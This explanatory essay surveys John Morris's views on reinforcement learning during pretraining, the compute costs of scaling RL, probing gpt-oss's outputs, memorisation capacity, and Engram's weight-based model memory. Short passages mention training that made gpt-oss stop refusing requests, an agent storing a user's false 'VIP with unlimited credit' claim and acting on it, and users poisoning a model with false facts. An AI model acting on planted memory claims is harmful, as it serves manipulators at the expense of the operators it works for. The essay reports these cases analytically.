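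The trained model predicted 23.8% of hard tokens correctly, up from 20.4% for the original model without thinking, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, rose from 68.9 to 71.1. The new reward's contribution is harder to judge because the study lacks a good comparison. Dong and colleagues also trained a copy in the ordinary way on the same text, but this badly damaged its reasoning and cut its score on a set of checkable questions from 51.2 to 10.7.

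### Later tests of the idea

NVIDIA came closest to testing Morris's version. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) had a model think before predicting one randomly chosen token in each document. The reward was the log-probability the model assigned to the true token, minus the log-probability assigned by a slightly older copy that didn't think. In the example of the 48 patients, the reward would be 2.49, the difference between the two losses. Their best settings used 16 attempts per token and up to 2,048 tokens of thinking.

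The most important comparison gave RLP and ordinary pretraining equal computation. Thinking takes so much computation that ordinary pretraining could process 35 times as much text with the same amount. Even so, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.4 on maths and science tests after RLP and 38.0 after ordinary pretraining. The text was reasoning material, but RLP also raised the average from 34.2 to 42.1 when the researchers used question-and-answer pairs from web pages.

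In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained models to predict the next sentence instead of the next token, and used another language model to judge whether the prediction meant the same as the original. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 31.3 to 39.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers compared it with the same model before this training, so the extra computation may explain some of the gain.

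In both projects, much of the advantage disappeared once the models also went through conventional RL with a verifier.

| Test | Lead before conventional RL | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 1.7 billion parameters, average score | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 12 billion parameters, average score | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| Li and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, AIME 2024 maths competition | 6.6 | 2.3 |

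The 12-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU rose from 54 to 79 after RLP on just 250 million tokens. It had already been trained on nearly 20 trillion, so it's hard to believe that new facts explain the gain. Most likely it got better at using what it had already learned, which again fits Morris's belief that RL elicits abilities. Some of the gain remained after later training in every case, so the idea has some value, but nobody in these studies tried it on anything like the whole web.

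*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) criticises this family of methods for relying on a single fixed continuation, which can't replace a real check of the reasoning. A story that continues "She ordered" might go on with "tea" or "soup", and a model that guesses the wrong one hasn't reasoned badly. Morris's comparison with checking a maths answer leaves this out. A reward based on probability is more forgiving than one for exact matches, because the model can divide probability among several plausible words, but it still has little to learn from thinking about such tokens.

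Researchers at FAIR, Morris's old group at Meta, doubt that the original text is the right target. Their paper, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger model to rewrite passages and judge several possible continuations, so that the model in training could write something better than a bad web page instead of copying it. Their best version won 86.3% of quality comparisons against ordinary pretraining. However, the method needs a good model as the judge, whereas Morris's proposal needs only the text.

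### How much does more RL buy?

Even with unlimited data, RL might be a poor use of computing power. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. When the model did 100 times as much thinking, its score on the AIME competition rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI did 100 times as much RL, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. OpenAI's later chart for o3 was roughly consistent with this.

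Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computation as the one before. Others have estimated that matching such a jump takes 1,000 times as much thinking. Ord doubled the number of zeros to estimate that it would take a million times as much RL. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he estimated that an hour of RL gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information to learn from than an hour of pretraining.

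RL had improved models for little extra compute only because companies started with so little of it. Suppose RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. Ten times as much RL then raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. If Grok 4's pretraining was about as large as Grok 3's, xAI was already using close to 10²⁶ FLOPs for RL when Morris published his roadmap.

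Readers of Ord's post objected that RL also raises the best score a model can reach, however long it thinks. Few people would expect Grok 4 without its RL to match the finished model just by thinking 100 times longer. Ord replied that most of the benefit comes from longer thinking. RL makes that possible, but users have to pay for it every time they use the model.

Another reader pointed out that a fixed inefficiency would shift Ord's curve sideways without making it shallower. Answers that get longer during training could make it shallower. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the computation allows only 10 times as many steps. Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite fit. The same reader expected returns to improve once developers added more data as well as computation, which is similar to Morris's case for training on the web.

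The largest open study of the question appeared the same month. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to work out how scores grow with RL. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey, gives the formula:

r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here r is the score after an amount of computation C, r₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, B sets how quickly the score approaches that ceiling, and C_mid is the computation that gives half the total gain. A hypothetical model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B equal to 1, reaches 40% at the midpoint and 56% with ten times as much computation. Another tenfold increase adds less than 4 points.

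The researchers fitted this curve to the early part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it closely matched the final result. They also found that training methods have different ceilings, so a method that looks good in a small test may be the wrong one to scale. According to the survey, a larger model needed only a sixth of the RL computation to match an 8-billion-parameter one. This supports Morris's old faith in bigger models and means that Ord's charts don't necessarily apply to every model. But Cheng and colleagues found that early results don't always predict final ones so well, and that their reliability depends on the training data and the test.

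Ord warned that companies might lose the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence. The proofs that OpenAI's models found a year later don't show whether he correctly estimated how much computation RL requires, because the company hasn't said how much RL it used to train those models.

### Has anyone run millions of steps?

Morris predicted that "before we know it" developers would run millions of steps of RL with verifiers. Published runs are far shorter. Cheng and colleagues still used 200 steps in October 2026, and Abdulsalam and colleagues did runs of more than 12,500 iterations, but on a tiny model. A company may have gone much further without disclosing it.

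Step counts are also a poor measure, since a developer can get more steps by making each one smaller. Each step in the run by Cheng and colleagues covered 512 problems, with 16 answers to each. A million steps of that size would take the model through its 48,000 problems more than 10,000 times. The developer would need far more problems, which the web could supply. Time is harder to find, because a million steps in a year leaves 32 seconds for each, and a model that writes 100 tokens a second needs 160 seconds for a 16,000-token answer. Developers can let the model generate new answers while it trains on earlier ones, but then it learns from answers by an older version of itself.

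## What do his posts on open-weight models and model memory show?

Companies rarely disclose exactly what they trained a model on, but outsiders can look for clues once they have its weights. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Morris posted a thread that month about an experiment with the smaller model. He gave it an empty prompt 10 million times, then mapped the outputs by topic and ran a classifier over them.

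Most of the outputs were mathematics and code. Without being asked, the model generated a problem about dominoes and tried to solve it over 5,000 separate times. Some outputs drifted from one language into another. Others contained what looked like leftovers from software that reads scanned pages, so Morris guessed that OpenAI had been scanning books. That guess is weak, because many scanned documents are already on the web.

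Morris cautioned that perhaps 100,000 or fewer of the 10 million outputs were mostly distinct. If there were 100,000 distinct outputs, each would appear 100 times on average, but the domino problem appeared about 5,000 times. The map therefore partly shows how often the model repeats itself.

### How much can outputs reveal about training data?

The main finding fits what OpenAI had already published. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes pretraining text "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge", followed by reinforcement learning on problems from coding, maths, science and other fields. Morris's outputs can't show which stage led to the finding. A model that spent the last part of its training solving problems may start solving them whenever it is given nothing else to do, even if most of its pretraining text was about something else.

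The prompt format matters too. OpenAI trained the models on a chat format called Harmony that uses special markers to show where each message begins, who wrote it, and whether it's private reasoning or an answer for the user. OpenAI says using the format correctly is critical to getting the best out of the models. In *What GPT-OSS20b Outputs Tell Us About Its Training and Behavior*, a blog post about an attempted replication, Abed K says Morris most likely left the format out.

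Abed K gave the model single words without the Harmony markers. "Pasta" led to code for a desktop program, and "Spirit" to Java code for game objects. This seems to be only limited support for Morris, because Abed K analysed just 10 outputs in depth. Abed K also measured how far each passage's meaning was from the prompt's without a baseline, so it's unclear how far an ordinary paragraph about pasta would be from the word "pasta". Abed K didn't run the same words in the proper format. The model worked well when Abed K used Harmony to have it label the outputs, so the missing format probably explains at least some of the odd behaviour, a possibility Abed K also raises.

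Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution in *How much do language models memorize?*, where they argue that a model can output a string without having memorised it. Users can coax almost any string out of a model, and a model can answer a sum it has never seen. An empty prompt rules out coaxing, but the domino problem could still be the model's own variation on many similar problems.

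The weights offer some evidence that doesn't depend on a prompt. Every token has its own row of numbers in the model. Among English tokens in gpt-oss, the largest rows belong to very common tokens and to ones typical of reasoning, especially about code. This is consistent with a final stage of reinforcement learning on programming, although other things also affect the size of a row. The vocabulary includes phrases from Chinese spam and adult websites. The gpt-oss models can identify some of these phrases but not others, so the ones they recognise were presumably in their training data. This evidence is narrow but firmer than the guess about books. Neither method gives the proportions of different subjects in the trillions of tokens OpenAI used for pretraining.

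In a follow-up thread, Morris described further training that made the model write free text and stop refusing requests. According to VentureBeat (2025), he later clarified that this approximated the original model's outputs and did not recover its weights.

### Open and closed models

Morris needs open weights for much of his work, and the models he chooses are often Chinese. In *Scaling Compute on Context*, a conference talk about training models on private documents, Morris (2026) suggested starting from the open-weight model GLM-5.2. He joked that the alternative was to hack into Anthropic and steal Claude's weights. In a talk the year before, he cited MiniMax, a Chinese company that had published its reasons for keeping ordinary attention, to explain why developers still use it even though it requires so much computation. The American companies with the strongest models usually don't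 publish their weights or their reasons for such design choices.

His company, Engram, has the same constraint. Dan Biderman, its chief executive and one of Morris's co-founders, said in *Memory and Continual Learning*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, that Engram's method needs access to a model's weights. Engram could work with a company that keeps its weights private, but open models are easiest.

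In August 2025, an open model could perform nearly as well as some closed ones. In OpenAI's tests, the larger gpt-oss model came close to o4-mini, one of the company's closed models. Without tools, the smaller gpt-oss model scored 91.7% on the AIME 2025 maths competition, just below the larger one's 92.5%. The gap was wider on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where the smaller model scored 71.5% and the larger one 80.1%. OpenAI attributes this to smaller models doing worse on tasks that depend more on knowledge.

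### Was memory a breakthrough?

In a June 2025 thread, Morris named reasoning and memory as the year's two breakthroughs. Reasoning was an easy choice because nearly every leading developer was by then training reasoning models, but memory is harder to defend. In Morris's work, memory means lasting knowledge that a model gains after its main training, such as the contents of a company's files. A chatbot that saves notes about a user and pastes them into the next prompt has a kind of memory, but its weights don't change.

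A year later, Morris described the field as very early. He listed nine names for it, including "sleep-time compute", "dreaming" and "machine studying", and said that none of the methods he had surveyed could keep improving a model as developers added computation.

NVIDIA has since described a method in which a model compresses what it is reading into its weights by predicting the next token. NVIDIA mainly reports prediction loss and speed as the text gets longer. Those measures are useful, but Morris found in his own experiment that a model can predict a document well and still be unable to do much with it.

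### How many bits fit in a parameter?

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise, which is useful to know before asking one to remember a company's files. They trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them.

Suppose each token in a 100-token string is a random choice from 1,024 possibilities. Each token takes 10 bits to record, so the string holds 1,000 bits. If the trained model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, a compression program that uses the model needs only 2 bits per token, or 200 for the string. The model has therefore memorised 800 bits. In general,

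memorised information = H(X) − H(X | model)

where H(X) is the number of bits needed to record the data alone, and H(X | model) is the number needed with the model's help. The researchers added up this quantity over all the strings and repeated the experiment with larger datasets. The total rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the 16 gigabytes its weights occupy. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

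The paper's example of a modern model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. That's nearly 2,000 times as much as the model could memorise, although text is easier to compress than random strings. In experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to rely more on general patterns. The researchers predicted that outsiders usually can't tell whether an average passage was in a modern model's training data. The website phrases in gpt-oss are an exception because they are so unusual.

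Other researchers have got quite different numbers. Allen-Zhu had earlier estimated 2 bits per parameter for models trained on each made-up fact 1,000 times. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) points out that the figure was 1 bit with only 100 exposures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris's method on another family of transformers and found about 0.8 bits. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found between 0.5 and 1 bit using random binary sequences. Their method counts a sequence only once the model predicts 90% of it correctly, so it leaves out partial memorization that Morris's method includes.

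These studies support the claim that capacity grows in proportion to model size, but the number of bits per parameter depends on the model, the data and the test. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold 0.8 gigabytes instead of 3.6. The models in Morris and colleagues' main capacity table also have fewer than 7 million parameters, so a figure for 8 billion is a long extrapolation.

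Repetition matters just as much for a company that wants a model to learn from its files, since an important fact may appear in them only once. Encouragingly, Nguyen and colleagues found that models memorised faster with practice, and their largest one-layer model could learn some new 100-bit sequences after seeing them once.

### The case for storing knowledge in weights

Morris gave his fullest argument about model memory in an hour-long talk, *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is* (Morris, 2025). A developer can give a model new information by pasting everything into the prompt, retrieving the relevant passages for each question, or training the information into the weights. Morris thinks people neglect training.

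He agreed that pasting a small collection into the prompt, such as one patient's medical record, works well. But long prompts slow the model down. According to one of his slides, one data-centre GPU running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model can produce 10,000 tokens a second when each user has 1,000 tokens of context, but only 130 a second when each has 128,000. Attention compares every token with every other, so 128,000 tokens make about 16 billion pairs.

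A model may also accept a long prompt without using it well. In late 2025, some developers advertised models that could take in one or two million tokens. Morris pointed to tests by the database company Chroma in which performance on one task fell badly at around 10,000 tokens when most of the text was irrelevant.

Retrieval keeps prompts short, but it can fetch the wrong passages. Morris described a collection in which half the documents were about Visa and half about Mastercard. A general embedding places both under credit cards, so a search about Visa may return documents about Mastercard. He had developed embeddings that take the rest of the collection into account, which helped. He considers questions that depend on connections among many documents harder, because a search may return only some of those documents. However, he admitted that it's difficult to build convincing benchmarks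 that ordinary retrieval can't solve. This weakens his case, since a serious flaw should be easy to demonstrate.

Training is also harder than it sounds. Morris's team trained a model on a financial report from the manufacturer 3M until it could predict the text perfectly. When they then asked it for a poem about 3M's 2025 financial year, it replied only, "The passage of a passage is a poem". The model had learned to reproduce the report but could no longer do anything else with it.

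A better approach is to turn the documents into varied training material. One method extracts the people, companies and ideas in a text and generates new passages about how they relate. Another, called Cartridges, has a model write and answer questions about the documents. It saves the result as a compact version of the record a model normally keeps while reading a prompt, so the original weights don't necessarily change. Several academics, including two of Morris's co-founders, developed Cartridges.

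Morris said that the gains from these methods also levelled off in Engram's early experiments, however much data the company generated or however long it trained. Once a model has learned all the practice material, it needs harder material. He wants the improved model to write that material itself, much as the Go program AlphaGo faced stronger opponents by playing against itself. His graph of performance that keeps rising showed the goal, and he gave no results showing that Engram had reached it.

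### Forgetting, and the case for retrieval

New training can also overwrite old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on one set of random sequences and then switched to another. By the end, the models had learned the second set and forgotten the first. When the researchers restored the layers that store most of the sequences to their state before the switch, the models recovered some of what they had forgotten. Real documents overlap more than random sequences do, so the forgetting should be less extreme, but it would still be a problem for a company if training its assistant on the expenses policy made it forget how to write Python.

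Developers can limit the damage by training only a small add-on, such as a LoRA, but the add-on can store only a limited amount. Morris gave the example of an add-on with 10 million trainable numbers, attached to a model with 10 billion. At 3.6 bits per number, it could hold 4.5 megabytes. Engram's example of a long legal contract is about 400 kilobytes, so the add-on could hold 11 of them, or two and a half at 0.8 bits per number. Compressing the text would let it hold several times more, but not a law firm's whole archive. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers could improve a model's maths because the model already had most of the knowledge it needed, but a model doesn't already know most of what private documents contain.

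Facts that change cause more trouble. A company that reverses a one-line policy can edit a file in seconds, but nobody can yet reliably find and replace one fact in a model's weights. An audience member asked Morris how a trained model would avoid repeating the old policy, and he had no established method to offer. Someone else asked about users who feed the system false information to sabotage it, and Morris said he hadn't considered that.

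External memory has similar problems. In Web Directions' *The Field Dispatch* (2026), a report on an engineering conference, Ananya Roy of Databricks warned that an agent without safeguards may save a user's claim to be "a VIP with unlimited credit" and then act on it. But an engineer can find and delete that note. Another speaker, Navan Tirupathi, argued that plain text files and keyword search beat specialised memory tools surprisingly often.

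*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues, contrary to the title of Morris's talk, that prompts plus external memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Its author is fairly confident of this but had not thoroughly reviewed the research. Stronger evidence comes from Cornell, where Morris did his doctorate. Artzi (2026) reports on models designed to keep facts outside their weights. One with 360 million parameters predicted text better than an equal-sized model trained on 40 times as much data. It also did about as well as GPT-4o mini on a test of factual questions, and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If small models can do this by looking facts up, storing those facts in the weights seems to waste limited space.

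Jessy Lin, another Engram co-founder, gave a reasonable reply to this sort of argument in the interview with Sequoia Capital. Lin said a model that has to look up every basic fact can't get far in a chain of reasoning and may miss connections that nobody prompted it to search for. Biderman similarly said that a model needs some knowledge to determine what to search for.

In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. When an audience member challenged him, Morris said that weights are an underused place to store knowledge, but not necessarily the best place for everything. He imagined a system that trains perhaps once a day and still retrieves documents for every question. Biderman called the question of what belongs in the weights "an unsolved problem". According to AI Engineer, Engram's research with the legal AI company Harvey combines trained memory with structured notes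 and document search.

### Engram's claims

Morris now has a commercial interest in the case for storing knowledge in a model's weights through Engram, which aims to give each organisation a model that has already studied its documents and knows them as a long-serving employee would. Engram launched on 23 June 2026 with $98 million in funding, according to Venture Capital Access Online's *Engram Launches with $98M to Build AI That Actually Knows Your Organization* (2026). It had 13 employees, according to CTech's *AI startup Engram raises $98 million at $600 million valuation*.

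Engram says in its launch announcement that its models match or outperform frontier models while using up to 100 times fewer tokens. Kleiner Perkins, one of its investors, puts the figure at 1 to 10% of the tokens. Biderman said on the podcast that some questions take Engram's models 100 tokens and the best frontier models 100,000. Notion and Microsoft are only testing the models. A Notion co-founder made a more modest claim in the announcement, that they use an order of magnitude fewer tokens with quality approaching that of frontier models.

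Using fewer tokens per question saves money overall only if customers ask enough questions to cover the cost of having Engram's model study their files first. Suppose studying a collection costs as much as processing 100 million tokens, and each question then takes 100 tokens instead of 100,000. It would take about 1,000 questions to recover the cost of studying. With Notion's smaller saving, at 10,000 tokens per question, it would take about 1,100. If the files change so much that the model has to study them again every day, the customer would need to ask that many questions every day. Morris conceded in 2025 that the approach was more expensive overall than existing systems, and he didn't say how many documents or questions would make it worthwhile.
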